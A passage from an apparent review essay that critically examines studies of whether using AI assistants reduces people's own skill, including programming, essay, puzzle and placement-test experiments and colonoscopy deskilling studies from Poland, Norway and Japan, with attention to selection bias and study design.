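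This design could help distinguish a loss of skill from an after-effect. If people had lost skill, their performance at the start of each session should have declined too, days after their last conversation. A decline that appeared only right after a conversation would suggest something temporary, such as tiredness or having got used to a second opinion. No group went through the four weeks without AI, so the decline could also have come from boredom with the task or harder items.

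A longer study covers 30 months and 26,811 secondary-school students in China. Trattner reports that Strömberg and colleagues (2026) estimated higher homework scores but lower closed-book exam scores after students started using AI, and lower entrance exam scores in the longer run. The researchers didn't assign anyone to use AI. They relied on differences in when students started using it, a method that works only if the scores of early and late adopters would otherwise have followed similar trends. If students tended to turn to AI when they were starting to fall behind, the estimate would wrongly attribute that decline to AI.

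Rismanchian and colleagues' data go back further, with 3.2 million interactions on an online learning platform over ten years. *PAUSE* (2026) reports that after ChatGPT's release, students in their analysis spent much less time on problems that AI could easily solve, and there was a lasting decline on supervised tests. The students could have spent less time because they were less willing to struggle with the problems, or because they pasted them into ChatGPT to save time.

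Liu told Live Science that researchers would need to follow the same people for a long time, testing them regularly on many kinds of task, to find out how small acts of relying on AI add up. If researchers also recorded which problems people skipped, and paid a random half of the participants for correct answers, they could see whether willingness recovers between sessions while skill does not.

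## What people did while the help was available

Two people can use the same chatbot for the same half hour and do very different amounts of thinking. Fan uses Z for the assigned condition, meaning the interface, defaults and instructions that determine what help the assistant offers. That help can range from finished answers through hints and feedback to an evaluation of the user's own attempt. A is the realized allocation, meaning the parts of the work the user actually does. Fan prefers to treat A as a profile across the parts of a task, since someone might plan an essay herself, let the assistant draft it, and then check every sentence.

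Researchers can assign Z at random, but the user determines A. A student with a hint-giving tutor may click through the hints until one gives the solution away, and a student with an answer-giving chatbot may work out why the answer is right. The Turkish trial randomized which classes got GPT Tutor, but not how hard each student thought about the hints. Fan counts three experiments that have randomized Z and none that has randomized A.

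Comparing users by what they chose to do can therefore be badly misleading about the effect of the help. Suppose that, whatever they ask a chatbot for, half of a class would score 80 on a later test and the other half would score 50. Four in five of the stronger students ask for explanations, and four in five of the weaker ones ask for answers. The students who asked for explanations would average 74 and the others 56, an 18-point gap, even though the kind of help had no effect on anyone's score.

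Trattner adds that what people do with an interface can differ from how it feels to them. He cites an experiment by Liao and Sundar in which people used a misleading AI assistant. Interfaces that had them verify its claims lowered their trust in it, but the researchers detected no change in how much control people felt they had. A trial that compares two interfaces estimates the effect of each as a whole. It doesn't show whether extra effort, a feeling of control or something else produced that effect.

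### Programmers learning a new library

Shen and Tamkin (2026), in *How AI Impacts Skill Formation*, tested 52 programmers and then watched screen recordings to see how those given an AI assistant had used it. All of them wrote Python at least weekly, and none had used Trio, a Python library for programs that do several things at once. They had up to 35 minutes to write two short programs with Trio, one a timer that prints every passing second while other functions run. A randomly chosen half had an assistant built on GPT-4o, which could see their code and would write the full solution if asked. Both groups had instructions and web search. Everyone then took a 27-point quiz, without AI, on Trio's concepts, reading code and finding bugs.

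The AI group scored 4.15 points lower on average, a difference of 0.738 standard deviations (p = 0.010). With only 26 people in each group, the 95% interval is wide, from roughly 0.2 to 1.3 standard deviations.

Shen and Tamkin describe the difference as 17%, and Fan writes that the AI group "scored 17% lower". The 17 is in percentage points, since Anthropic, the AI company whose fellowship programme the study came from, gives the averages as 50% for the AI group and 67% for the control group. The AI group therefore got about a quarter fewer marks than the control group. (A difference of 4.15 points out of 27 is 15.4 percentage points, so the figures don't quite agree.) In the Turkish trial, 17% was a share of the control group's score and came to only 5.4 points out of 100, so the two results are less similar than they appear.

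The AI group finished about two minutes sooner, but the difference was not significant (p = 0.391). Four people in the control group ran out of time on the second program, while everyone in the AI group finished it. The control group did better on the quiz even though some of its members had completed less of the work.

Shen and Tamkin told participants to work as fast as they could and paid everyone a flat 150 dollars. Participants knew a quiz was coming, but the instructions still gave them a reason to let the assistant write the code. A programmer who expected to use Trio for years might have behaved differently.

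Asking people not to use AI may not stop them. In Shen and Tamkin's pilot studies, 35% of the no-AI group on the first platform used AI anyway, and about 25% still did after a more explicit warning. For the main study, the researchers moved to another platform and checked screen recordings.

From the recordings, Shen and Tamkin sorted 24 of the 26 AI users into six patterns:

| What people did | People | Quiz score | Minutes |
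|---|---|---|---|
| Had the AI write code, then asked questions to understand it | 2 | 86% | 24 |
| Asked for code and an explanation together | 3 | 68% | 24 |
| Asked only about concepts and wrote the code themselves | 7 | 65% | 22 |
| Had the AI write all the code | 4 | 39% | 19.5 |
| Asked a question or two at first, then handed over the coding | 4 | 35% | 22 |
| Repeatedly asked the AI to fix or check their code | 4 | 24% | 31 |

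The twelve people in the first three rows averaged about 69%, slightly above the control group, and the twelve in the last three averaged about 33%. The people in the last three rows left the coding or debugging to the assistant, and their scores appear to account for the whole deficit. However, the groups are tiny, and the 86% comes from only two people, so one bad quiz would have changed it a lot. Anthropic also says the analysis does not show that the patterns caused the scores.

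The four people in the last row of the table took the longest and scored the lowest. They may have learned little because the assistant did their debugging, or they may have kept asking it for help because they hadn't understood Trio in the first place.

Asking for explanations didn't by itself distinguish one AI user from another, since 21 of the 25 with recordings asked for at least one. The group as a whole still did worse than the controls. Typing out the assistant's code didn't seem to help either. The nine people who copied it by hand took about as long as the control group, but their quiz scores were similar to those of the nine who pasted it. Disabling pasting might therefore slow users down without teaching them anything.

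The errors participants ran into may be a better clue to what the AI group missed. The typical control participant ran into three errors and the typical AI user only one. Some of the controls' errors came from misunderstanding how Trio runs functions, a topic the quiz also covered. The groups differed most on the debugging questions, which would make sense if the controls had gained practice by fixing their own mistakes. However, Shen and Tamkin had not planned this comparison.

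The control group also reported learning more, so these programmers' sense of their own learning was roughly right, unlike that of the Harvard physics students who preferred the lecture. Both groups said they had enjoyed the task. Some AI users wrote that they had been "lazy" or wished they had paid more attention. However, they answered the survey after the quiz, when they had just seen what they didn't know. Their ratings might have been quite different if collected while the code was still on the screen.

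### Explanations and generated text

In the Middlebury trial by Contractor and Reyes, students who could use AI led those who could not by 7.2 percentage points on the same-day test and by 3.9 a week later. Just over half of the lead remained when measured in percentage points, and about three-quarters when measured in standard deviations. The estimates are uncertain enough that the benefit may not have faded at all.

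Students with AI access were more likely to break the rules on the same-day test, for example by consulting outside resources, even with proctors in the room. Excluding everyone who admitted breaking the rules reduces the same-day gain from 0.28 to 0.15 standard deviations. Neither the students nor the proctors reported any rule-breaking in the second session a week later, so the smaller gain measured then is more trustworthy.

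About 70 of the students with access used the ChatGPT account they were given. A research assistant read their conversations and classified each student by whether the AI had worked with them, mostly by explaining concepts, or done the work for them, mostly by drafting and editing the essay. The table compares each group with the control group, in standard deviations. Students had access to AI only for the first essay.

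| Use of AI | Share of users | First essay | Same-day test | Essay a week later | Test a week later |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mostly explanations | 61% | +0.09 | +0.34 | +0.23 | +0.24 |
| Both | 27% | +0.89 | +0.58 | +0.25 | +0.28 |
| Mostly generated text | 9% | +1.50 | +0.29 | −0.14 | −0.24 |

The students who had the AI write for them, about six people (9% of 70), handed in the best essays but showed no clear benefit on a test a week later (p = 0.538). That fits the usual warning about help that gives answers, but with so few students, the test result is compatible with a sizeable loss, no effect or even a gain.

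The warning applies less clearly to students who both had the AI generate text and asked it for explanations. A detector classified 57% of their essay text as AI-generated, yet they had the largest gain on the same-day test. Generating text may do little harm to students who also ask what it means. Similarly, two of Shen and Tamkin's programmers did well after having the AI write their code. The students who relied on generated text also spent about a third less time reading and searching than those who asked for explanations, and they may have learned less because they read less.

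Contractor and Reyes also found that these students' essay advantage fell by 1.64 standard deviations between the two sessions. Stable differences in ability can't explain a fall within the same people. But the advantage fell mostly because ChatGPT had written much of the first essay. This is a removal gap, so we can infer little from it about how delegating affected their learning.

Students randomly assigned AI access in this trial spent 5.3 percentage points less of their time on writing and 4.4 points more on reading and searching, while total time hardly changed. Because assignment was random, the average shift towards reading can be attributed to AI access, even though the tool could write the essay. Contractor and Reyes's explanation is that AI makes an hour of reading more productive, because a student can ask about whatever she doesn't follow, while delegation removes part of her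 reason to learn. The first effect seems to have been larger in their trial, but it might not be at home, where a student could finish the essay in ten minutes and do something else.

### A price on asking for help

In the logic-puzzle experiment, Wu and colleagues tried to influence how often people used a simulated AI by randomly assigning them to lose either 0.1 or 0.18 points per request. A solved puzzle earned one point, and the AI was always right. People with the smaller deduction made 6.67 requests on average and the others made 3.33, but the numbers varied so much between people that even this difference was uncertain (one-sided p < 0.10). Of the 82 people with access to the AI, 33 never used it.

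Randomly assigning the price of help can in principle remove the selection problem, because participants don't choose their group. The lower-price group made about 3.3 more requests and improved by 0.34 fewer correct objects per minute, so each extra request would have reduced improvement by about 0.1 objects per minute. This calculation assumes that the price affected learning only through the number of requests, and here the price changed behaviour too little for the estimate to be very informative. A larger price difference, such as free help versus help at half a point, would give a better estimate.

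Wu and colleagues instead used a statistical model. It treats each person's ability as something nobody can observe directly, and accuracy and speed as two noisy signs of it. Someone who places more objects correctly in less time probably has higher ability. The model estimates ability before and after the practice phase and relates the change to what the person did in between:

δᵢ = α₀ + α₁θᵢ + α₂Sᵢ + noise

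Here θᵢ is person i's ability at the start and δᵢ is the change, so ability at the end is θᵢ + δᵢ. Sᵢ is what Wu and colleagues call solo share, the fraction of the time on each practice puzzle before the person first asked for help, averaged over the puzzles. Including θᵢ matters because people who started worse tended to improve more.

People who worked alone for longer before asking for help tended to gain more ability (α₂ = 0.125, 95% interval 0.002 to 0.246). When Wu and colleagues replaced this measure, solo share, with the number of requests, they found no association. They conclude that preserving independent reasoning matters more than how often people ask.

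The evidence for this conclusion is limited because the interval only just excludes zero and solo share is a crude measure of thinking. Solo share equals 100% for everyone who never asked for help, including all 42 people who had no AI to ask. It also ignores everything after the first request. Someone who asks for one object after five seconds and then works out the other five alone scores near zero, while someone who stares at the puzzle for two minutes before asking gets a high score.

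The experiment also gives a simple reason why assisted scores overpredict later ones. Suppose two people each place four objects per minute during practice, but one of the second person's four comes from the AI, so their own rates are four and three. A prediction based only on practice speed might be 3.5 for both, which is too low for the first person and too high for the second. Wu and colleagues found errors in these directions. The same errors would appear even if using the AI hadn't harmed anyone's learning, so overprediction is a reason to distrust assisted scores but isn't evidence that people learned less.

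### Substituting for practice and adding to it

Teachers often respond to findings like these by advising students to use AI to complement their own work. In *AI Meets the Classroom* (2024), Lehmann, Cornelius and Sting doubt that this advice will be enough, because people find it hard to control themselves and the models keep getting more capable. They report that a small change to the interface of a real language model, meant to discourage passive or superficial use while leaving students with plenty of help, can improve learning. If so, a developer could improve learning by changing how students use the model, without relying on their willpower.

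A developer would still need to know whether the students were substituting or complementing, which usage records often can't show. Yao (2026), in *When the Scaffold Stays On*, studied 10,419 users of Codeforces, a website for programming practice and contests, between 2018 and 2025. Codeforces doesn't supervise its users or enforce any restriction on AI. Some of them also reach the International Collegiate Programming Contest or the International Olympiad in Informatics, which ban AI in their qualifying rounds and supervised finals.

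Yao couldn't see who used AI, so he inferred it from a "signature" in people's practice records: solving more problems on the first attempt, needing fewer attempts per solved problem, and making fewer quick retries to fix bugs. Among users who don't appear on the rosters of either contest, a signature one standard deviation stronger after ChatGPT's release was associated with about 18 fewer points of rating growth, roughly 6% of their average gain. Among users on the rosters, the association was smaller and not significant. At the collegiate contest, recent entrants who had shifted further towards the signature were on teams that scored somewhat higher (p = 0.055).

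Yao suggests that the qualifying rounds filter out people who let AI replace their practice and keep those who practise with its help. This could be right, but the signature can have other causes. A programmer who stops improving and sticks to easy problems will solve more problems on the first attempt, just as one who improves will. In Yao's favour, the difference between users on and off the rosters was near zero among people who joined before AI tools existed and grew with each later cohort. However, the shift towards the signature doesn't closely coincide with the release of either GitHub Copilot or ChatGPT.

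Fan summarises the study as finding smaller skill gains for "substitute-style but not complement-style users". This overstates the finding, because Yao inferred users' style, rather than observing it, from whether they had passed difficult qualifying rounds without AI, which depends heavily on ability. The collegiate contest is a good test of unassisted performance, but its entrants are very far from a random sample of users.

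### Who asks for explanations

Contractor and Reyes's own model predicts a selection problem. A student in the model has AI write her essay when its version is good enough compared with her own, and the more she cares about learning, the better the AI's version must be. Students who delegate would therefore tend to be those who cared less about learning to begin with, and they might have done worse a week later even if ChatGPT had not written their essays. The same doubt applies to the gap between people who asked for hints and those who asked for answers in Liu and colleagues' fractions experiment.

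Shen and Tamkin's data show how selection can mislead. The control group spent more time actively coding than the AI group and scored higher, which suggests that coding helps people learn. But within each group, people who spent more time coding scored lower. Experienced programmers needed less time and already knew more. Someone who looked only at the AI group might therefore have wrongly concluded that writing code hinders learning to program.

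Some of the evidence counts against selection as the full explanation. Wu and colleagues measured ability before anyone had AI, and controlling for it did not remove the association with solo share. This accounts for differences in skill at logic puzzles, but not for differences in patience or interest. Someone who enjoys puzzles will both wait longer before asking for help and learn more.

Four programmers asked questions during the first Trio task and handed the second over to the AI, so what they learned from each task can be compared. According to Shen and Tamkin, they did badly when tested largely because they hadn't mastered any of the second task's concepts. General ability can't explain why the same people learned less from one task than from the other. But there were only four of them, and they may have handed over the second task because they found it harder or were getting tired.

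Yao also describes a three-month experiment by Autor and colleagues with patent lawyers. When junior lawyers who had used AI later worked without it, they did no better or worse on average than juniors in the control group, but more of their scores were either poor or good. AI access was assigned at random, so differences in ability between the groups probably do not explain the wider spread. The spread suggests that AI helped some juniors and set others back, but it does not show that the way they used AI made the difference.

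The best evidence comes from experiments that give everyone the same AI tool and randomly steer some people towards learning from it. Contractor and Reyes found six of these. In four, the people who got the steering did better on a later test:

- Kreijkes and colleagues required students to take notes, and found gains of 0.13 to 0.14 standard deviations.
- In the Turkish trial, students whose tutor withheld answers did 0.18 standard deviations better than those whose chatbot gave them, although their tutor also had the correct solutions.
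- Gallegos gave written guidance on using the AI, and found a gain of 0.22.
- Hou and colleagues led people through a structured sequence of prompts, and found a gain of 0.78.

In the fifth study, Bassner and colleagues did not detect more learning from a tutor designed to support learning than from ChatGPT. The sixth study is the hardest to reconcile with the view that copying lowers scores. Franco and colleagues gave students written guidance that reduced how often they pasted questions into the AI, but exam scores did not rise. Students who copied and pasted heavily still scored below the control group's average. Selection could explain both results, since students who were already likely to score lower may have pasted more. The guidance may also have reduced pasting too little to affect exam scores.

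Selection probably doesn't explain everything, because nobody in the six experiments chose whether to be steered. We can't tell from these experiments how much of the gap between, for example, Shen and Tamkin's 33% and 69% is due to selection. In most of them, steering produced much smaller differences than that gap.

An experiment could answer this by first asking every student whether she would rather have finished answers or explanations, then assigning her one or the other at random, regardless of her preference. Both would be based on the same correct solutions. Half of the students who wanted answers would get explanations instead. If they did better on a later test than the half who got answers, a difference in motivation couldn't account for it, because both halves had made the same choice. If explanations helped only the students who had asked for them, steering everybody towards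 explanations would do little good.

The researchers would still have randomized Z and not A, since a student can skim an explanation as easily as an answer. Requiring students to make an attempt before they see any help would narrow the difference between Z and A, and recordings like Shen and Tamkin's would show who typed nonsense to get past the requirement. Ratings collected before the test would show how much approval a developer would lose by giving explanations to people who wanted answers.

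## Before-and-after comparisons without randomization

In most of the studies so far, researchers chose at random who would have AI, but clinics don't usually introduce equipment that way. When four Polish clinics installed AI for colonoscopy, all their doctors started using it at about the same time, so researchers could only compare the doctors' later work with their earlier work.

In a colonoscopy, a doctor (the endoscopist) guides a camera through the large bowel to look for polyps, growths on the bowel's lining. Adenomas are polyps that can become cancer. The adenoma detection rate (ADR) is the share of colonoscopies in which the endoscopist finds at least one adenoma, and patients of endoscopists with higher rates tend to be better protected against bowel cancer. The AI marks suspicious spots on the video screen as the camera moves.

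### Four Polish centres

*Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, 2025, *The Lancet Gastroenterology & Hepatology*) examined the work of 19 endoscopists between September 2021 and March 2022. Each had done more than 2,000 colonoscopies, and they averaged almost 28 years of experience. The centres installed the AI between 25 November and 14 December 2021 as part of a larger trial. After that, the AI turned on or off automatically depending on the date, which the trial used to assign patients at random. The researchers excluded the first 100 colonoscopies at each centre after installation, while the doctors got used to the AI, and compared only examinations done without it before and after installation.

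Before AI was introduced, the endoscopists found adenomas in 226 of 795 unassisted colonoscopies (28.4%). Afterwards, they found adenomas in 145 of 648 unassisted colonoscopies (22.4%). The rate fell by 6.0 percentage points (95% interval 1.6 to 10.5). After adjustment for patients' age, sex and alarm symptoms such as weight loss, the odds of finding an adenoma were 0.69 times the earlier odds (interval 0.53 to 0.89).

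The larger trial's randomization doesn't cover this before-and-after comparison. It should make the patients seen on AI days similar to those seen on non-AI days, but it didn't determine whether a patient came in October or February. Comparing the two kinds of day also can't reveal skill loss by itself, because the same endoscopists worked on both.

The detection rate fell at all four centres, though by very different amounts:

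| Centre | Before AI | After AI, without assistance | Change in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 58 of 197 (29.4%) | 33 of 157 (21.0%) | −8.4 |
| 2 | 43 of 198 (21.7%) | 23 of 110 (20.9%) | −0.8 |
| 3 | 79 of 199 (39.7%) | 53 of 192 (27.6%) | −12.1 |
| 4 | 46 of 201 (22.9%) | 36 of 189 (19.0%) | −3.8 |

Without Centre 3, the overall fall would be 4.5 points, with an interval from a fall of 9.5 to a rise of 0.6. Rates fell most at the two centres that started highest. Budzyń and colleagues acknowledge that this could be regression to the mean, since a centre with an unusually high rate in autumn will probably have a more typical one in winter. But regression to the mean should also have raised the rates at the centres that started low, and those fell slightly too. It is therefore a better explanation of the differences between centres than of the overall drop.

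Most of the endoscopists found adenomas less often after the AI arrived, and only four found them more often. The five women's detection rate fell from 37.5% to 22.4%, while the 14 men's fell from 25.2% to 22.4%, a change that was not statistically significant. If each group had kept its earlier rate, the endoscopists would have found adenomas in about 40 more colonoscopies in the later period, and the five women would have accounted for about 26 of those, or two-thirds. The regression allows endoscopists to differ in their usual detection rate but, as the paper describes it, assumes that AI changed everyone's odds by the same factor. Because the changes varied so much, the uncertainty is probably larger than the published intervals indicate.

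The average number of advanced adenomas, the ones most likely to become cancer, hardly changed, from 0.062 per colonoscopy before to 0.063 after. This is only mildly reassuring, because the interval includes a fall of almost half. The endoscopists found cancer in six patients before and eight after, too few to compare.

### What else changed that winter

The later patients included more men (45.4% compared with 38.0%). Men were more likely to have an adenoma found (30.2% compared with 22.6%), so this change should have raised the detection rate by about half a percentage point. The later patients were also younger, with a median age of 59 instead of 62, which should have lowered the rate. Endoscopists found adenomas in 35.6% of patients aged 60 or over and in 14.8% of younger ones. For age alone to explain a fall of 6 percentage points, the share of older patients would have had to drop by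 about 29 percentage points, which seems unlikely when the median age fell by only three years.

Adjusting for these differences moved the odds ratio only from 0.70 to 0.69. However, the model used just two age groups and divided patients' reasons for coming into alarm symptoms and everything else. The second category included blood in a stool test, return checks, and unknown reasons, which accounted for more than a third of all patients. In *Artificial Intelligence in Colonoscopy* (Zhou, 2025), a gastroenterologist at Stanford argues that other differences between the patients probably remain.

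A bigger change came on 1 January 2022, when Poland suspended its colonoscopy screening programme. The centres used the free capacity to see patients from their waiting lists, and the number of examinations in the study rose from 795 before AI was introduced to 1,382 afterwards, including those done with AI. If the extra patients were at lower risk than usual, the detection rate would have fallen even if the doctors' skill had not changed. Roughly 42% of the later patients were extra, and an adenoma rate of about 14% among them, half the usual rate, would explain the whole drop. This is possible, but the adjusted result already takes some account of age, so the extra patients would have to be low-risk mostly for other reasons. If people with more worrying symptoms had been on the waiting lists, the bias could go the other way.

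The doctors may also have been busier and looked less carefully, but their total workload might not have risen, because they no longer had screening examinations to do. The researchers had no data on how long endoscopists spent inspecting the bowel while withdrawing the camera, which would help show whether they looked less carefully. They also had no records from the previous winter, which would show whether detection usually falls at that time of year.

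Zhou adds that the paper doesn't describe in detail how patients entered the study. It says the comparison covers all eligible diagnostic colonoscopies, but the four centres contributed 197, 198, 199 and 201 of them before the centres introduced AI, which is surprisingly even for four separate clinics. If somebody stopped collecting at about 200 records per centre, the result could depend on which 200 they took.

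The endoscopists could also see whether the AI was on. On days without it, they may have searched less thoroughly, either because they had come to rely on it or because they thought of those days as the trial's control condition. That would lower the detection rate without any loss of skill. Or they may have tried harder to show that they could manage alone, which would hide a loss of skill. They couldn't have been reacting to this study, though, because the researchers collected the records afterwards.

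Budzyń and colleagues suggest that reliance on AI makes clinicians less motivated, less focused and less responsible when they work without it. That would be closer to a removal after-effect than to skill loss, despite the word "deskilling" in their title. The short exposure to AI also supports this interpretation. The study counts 734 AI-assisted colonoscopies, or about 39 per endoscopist, though AI was also used in some of those the researchers left out. So few examinations seem more likely to have changed how carefully the endoscopists looked than to have erased a fifth of the ability they had built up over thousands.

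Two other results fit a change in the patients. On days with AI in the later period, the endoscopists found adenomas in 25.3% of patients, below the 28.4% they had found alone a few months earlier. In the randomized trials that Budzyń and colleagues cite, AI raised detection by an average of 8 percentage points. Either the endoscopists had become less careful even with AI, or the later patients had fewer adenomas to find. The average number of adenomas in patients who had any was also nearly the same in both periods, at 1.91 and 1.92. If endoscopists had started missing a fifth of all adenomas, they would have missed some in patients who had several, and this average should have fallen a little. It could have stayed the same if fewer patients had adenomas. But this is only weak evidence, because the average's interval is about 0.35 either way.

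### What control centres would add

Records from centres without AI would have helped with the screening suspension, the season and anything else that affected the whole country. Suppose that, over the same months, the rates had looked like this:

| | Before | After | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Centres that installed AI | 28% | 22% | −6 |
| Centres without AI | 32% | 28% | −4 |

The estimated effect of AI is then the change in the first group minus the change in the second, −6 − (−4) = −2 points. Economists call this a difference-in-differences estimate. The two groups don't need to start at the same level, because each centre is compared with its own past. If the centres without AI had stayed at 32%, the estimate would be −6 points. If they had fallen to 24%, it would be +2.

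The method assumes that both groups would have changed by the same amount without AI, which researchers call parallel trends. This assumption would fail if the centres with AI had taken more low-risk patients from the waiting lists than the other centres did. Nobody can check it directly, but it would be more believable if the two groups had changed by similar amounts for several years before AI was introduced.

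Adding control centres also makes the estimate less precise, because it then depends on four rates instead of two. If the control group had as many patients as the Polish study, the margin of error would grow from about 4.5 points to about 6.3. An estimate of −2 points would then be compatible with anything from a fall of 8 points to a rise of 4, so a useful study would need to be much larger.

Centres can act as controls for each other if they install the AI at different times, but the four Polish centres all installed it within three weeks, which was too close together. A hospital group that planned to install AI everywhere could choose the order at random and leave several months between centres. This would provide a randomized comparison, and every centre would still get the AI.

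Budzyń and colleagues point out that their result, if correct, also affects randomized trials of AI. In trials where the same doctors work with and without AI, their unassisted examinations may be worse than they were before they started using AI, which would make the AI look better than it is. Zhou replies that one would have to check whether the doctors in each trial's control group had been using AI.

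### Removing the AI in Norway

*Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists* (Pedersen, Mori and colleagues, 2026) came closer to a withdrawal test than the Polish study, in which endoscopists went on using AI on other days. Thirteen Norwegian endoscopists worked without AI, then with it, and then without it again, completing 5,013 colonoscopies in all. The outcome was the share of colonoscopies in which the endoscopist found a polyp of at least 5 millimetres, which can be recorded without a laboratory examining the tissue.

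The six experienced endoscopists found such a polyp in 28.3% of patients before the AI, 26.7% with it and 27.2% afterwards. The odds ratio for the last period compared with the first was 0.93, with an interval from 0.76 to 1.12. From a starting rate of 28.3%, that interval runs from a fall of about 5 percentage points to a rise of about 2. The study found no sign of skill loss but can't exclude a loss nearly as large as the fall in Poland. The AI also hadn't helped these endoscopists while they had it, and people who get nothing from a tool, or give it little attention, have less reason to rely on it.

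The seven less experienced endoscopists, who had each done between 100 and 1,000 colonoscopies, went from a rate of 31.9% to 39.5% with the AI and then to 36.3% without it. They seemed to keep over half of their gain, but almost all of what remained can be explained by a change in how many colonoscopies each of them did. Three of the seven, who had all started with fairly low rates, did only 14, 17 and 25 colonoscopies in the last period. If each of the seven had kept exactly their starting rate, the group's rate in that period would still have been 35.8%.

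All the endoscopists went through the three periods in the same order, and there was no control group. The less experienced group's last examinations came an average of 17 months after their first. Endoscopists at that stage may well improve with practice in that time, which could hide a loss caused by the AI. The share of this group's patients with inflammatory bowel disease, in whom endoscopists found fewer polyps, also fell from 26% to 15%.

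Pedersen and colleagues suggest that the effect in Poland may have been temporary and disappear once doctors stop using AI altogether. A temporary effect would fit a change in attention. But the two studies also differ in country, AI system, outcome and patients, any of which could explain the different results.

### Three years at one Japanese centre

Okumura, Kudo and colleagues (2025), in *Long-term impact of computer-aided adenoma detection*, looked for a decline over a longer period, from January 2021 to December 2023. Their centre put AI in half of its endoscopy units and divided patients equally between the rooms. The researchers matched patients examined with AI to similar patients examined without it, giving two groups of 2,356. They classed endoscopists as high detectors if their adenoma detection rate was at least 25% before the AI was introduced, and as low detectors otherwise.

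They followed performance with a cumulative sum, or CUSUM, a running total that rises when results are better than a target and falls when they are worse. In a simple version,

Sₙ = (x₁ − p) + (x₂ − p) + … + (xₙ − p),

where p is the target rate and x is 1 if the endoscopist finds an adenoma and 0 otherwise. With a target of 25%, each colonoscopy with an adenoma adds 0.75 and each one without subtracts 0.25. An endoscopist who finds adenomas in 30 of her first 100 patients reaches +5. If she then finds them in 22 of the next 100, she drops to +2. Her total is still above zero although she has become worse, so the direction of the line is what matters.

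In examinations without AI, the high detectors' curves stayed at a higher detection rate, and the low detectors' curves didn't change significantly. Okumura and colleagues conclude that unassisted detection did not decline. Their conclusion is slightly more convincing because regression to the mean should have lowered the detection rates of doctors who were classed as high detectors partly through luck.

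However, the curves can't show what would have happened without AI. Over three years, doctors may improve through practice or get better equipment, and Pedersen and colleagues note that such improvement could hide a loss of skill. A comparison group of endoscopists who never used AI would have helped. Matching doesn't solve this problem, because it makes the patients examined with and without AI more alike but doesn't account for changes in the endoscopists over time. The study also covers only one centre, and the matched analysis includes about a quarter of the 18,962 people who had a colonoscopy there.

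In February 2026, the journal published an exchange about the study. In *Artificial intelligence-supported polyp detection (CADe) at colonoscopy*, Henry and East (2026) point out that endoscopists working without AI found more of the dangerous growths, including invasive cancers at more than twice the rate. They suggest that AI may distract endoscopists by drawing their attention to trivial polyps. In *Reply to Henry and East*, Okumura and colleagues report 79 adenomas with severely abnormal cells and 31 invasive cancers in the group without AI, compared with 72 and 16 in the group with AI.

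The percentages in the reply, 4.6% and 3.0%, make the difference in severely abnormal adenomas look much larger than it is. They appear to be shares of all the growths found, and the AI group had more growths in total, so its severely abnormal ones made up a smaller share. Since the groups had equal numbers of patients, it is fairer to compare the counts, 79 and 72. The difference in cancers is harder to dismiss. If each cancer was in a different patient, a simple test gives a P value of about 0.03, compared with the 0.001 in the letter.

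The reply argues that these cancers averaged about 2 centimetres across, too large for AI to make much difference, so the patients in the two groups probably differed in ways the matching missed. This defence is reasonable, but it also weakens the study, because it means matched groups can still differ in how much disease there is to find. Neither letter settles whether the doctors lost skill, because the dispute is about examinations done with and without AI over the same three years. But Henry and East's objection raises a problem for all these studies. If using AI trains endoscopists to look for tiny polyps, the ADR could stay the same while they become worse at finding the growths that matter most.

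### Trainees and other specialties

Orzeszko, Gach and colleagues (2025), in *The implementation of computer-aided detection in an initial endoscopy training*, studied doctors who were new to colonoscopy and so had no existing skill to lose. Three doctors in Poland learned with AI and three without, each doing at least 500 supervised procedures. The researchers then compared the first 1,000 colonoscopies each doctor did independently and without AI. The doctors trained with AI had an adenoma detection rate (ADR) of 35.5%, compared with 30.3% for the others. They also took about a minute longer to inspect the bowel, though over a third of these times were missing. Orzeszko and colleagues think the doctors trained with AI may have learned to look more carefully because of the frequent alerts during training.

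The reported interval for the difference, 2.9 to 7.6 points, accounts for the number of patients (6,000) but not the number of doctors (six). Nobody assigned the doctors to their training at random or measured their ability beforehand. According to research that Orzeszko and colleagues cite, trainees' detection rates range from 14% to 36%, so a 5-point gap between two groups of three could easily come from which doctors were in each group. Even if all three AI-trained doctors had outperformed all three of the others, that would happen by chance one time in 20.

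In its reply, the Japanese group says that this study, the one by Budzyń and colleagues, and a 2025 retrospective study by Takasu and colleagues differ too much in periods, populations and methods to allow a definite conclusion.

There is even less evidence from other parts of medicine. Sánchez (2026), in *Augmentation or erosion?*, searched four databases up to August 2026 for studies across all specialties, and the only direct evidence he found on doctors' unassisted skill after using AI was the Polish study. His review is not exhaustive, as he selected the studies alone and does not include the Norwegian trial. The breast-screening experiments he describes test how AI affects readers while they are using it. In one, ten readers looked at mammograms with and without AI prompts, and on cancers that the AI had missed, their median sensitivity was 71% without the prompts and 39% with them.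 This shows that an AI can mislead readers when it fails to flag a cancer, but the readers didn't take a later test to see whether they had become worse without it.

Budzyń and colleagues call for randomized crossover trials, in which doctors would work with and without AI in a random order. To measure effects that last after AI is removed, a trial would also need a period in which no doctor has it. Detecting a fall from 28.4% to 22.4% with the usual 80% chance of success would take about 820 unassisted colonoscopies in each group if every examination were independent. In practice it would take more, because the same doctor's examinations tend to have similar results.

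### Word problems after ChatGPT

*Faster Completion, Less Learning* (Rismanchian, Uzun and colleagues, 2026) uses mathematics problems that are hard to give to a chatbot as its control group, because researchers can't find a control group of students living in a world without ChatGPT. The data come from ALEKS, an online learning platform owned by McGraw Hill. Students can paste a word problem into a chatbot and copy back the answer in seconds. Graph problems are much harder to give to a chatbot because students have to read a plot and move parts of it on the screen. If AI changed how students work, their behavior on the two kinds of problem should have diverged after ChatGPT's release in November 2022.

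Over eleven quarters, the time students spent on word problems fell relative to graph problems by 26.9% in college, 31.3% in high school and 9.0% in middle school, with no detectable change among ten-year-olds. In a separate set of 12 million answers from college placement tests, response times on word problems fell by 11.6% relative to graph problems when nobody supervised the test, but did not fall when somebody did. This pattern is hard to explain unless students were using AI.

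The evidence about learning comes from the same placement programme. Students typically take a first test without supervision, practise on the platform, and then take a second test that helps decide which mathematics course they can enter. One question in thirty on the second test is a randomly chosen extra, which avoids the bias of picking questions to suit each student. Over the eleven quarters, the odds of a correct answer to a word problem, relative to graph problems, fell by 25% on supervised tests and rose by 85% on unsupervised tests.

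These are changes in odds. If students had been getting 60% of the word problems right, a 25% fall in the odds would lower their score to about 53%. The interval for the supervised result runs from a fall of 44% to a fall of 2%, so the new score could be from about 46% to just under 60%. There were only 6,698 supervised answers, a tiny fraction of the data on response times.

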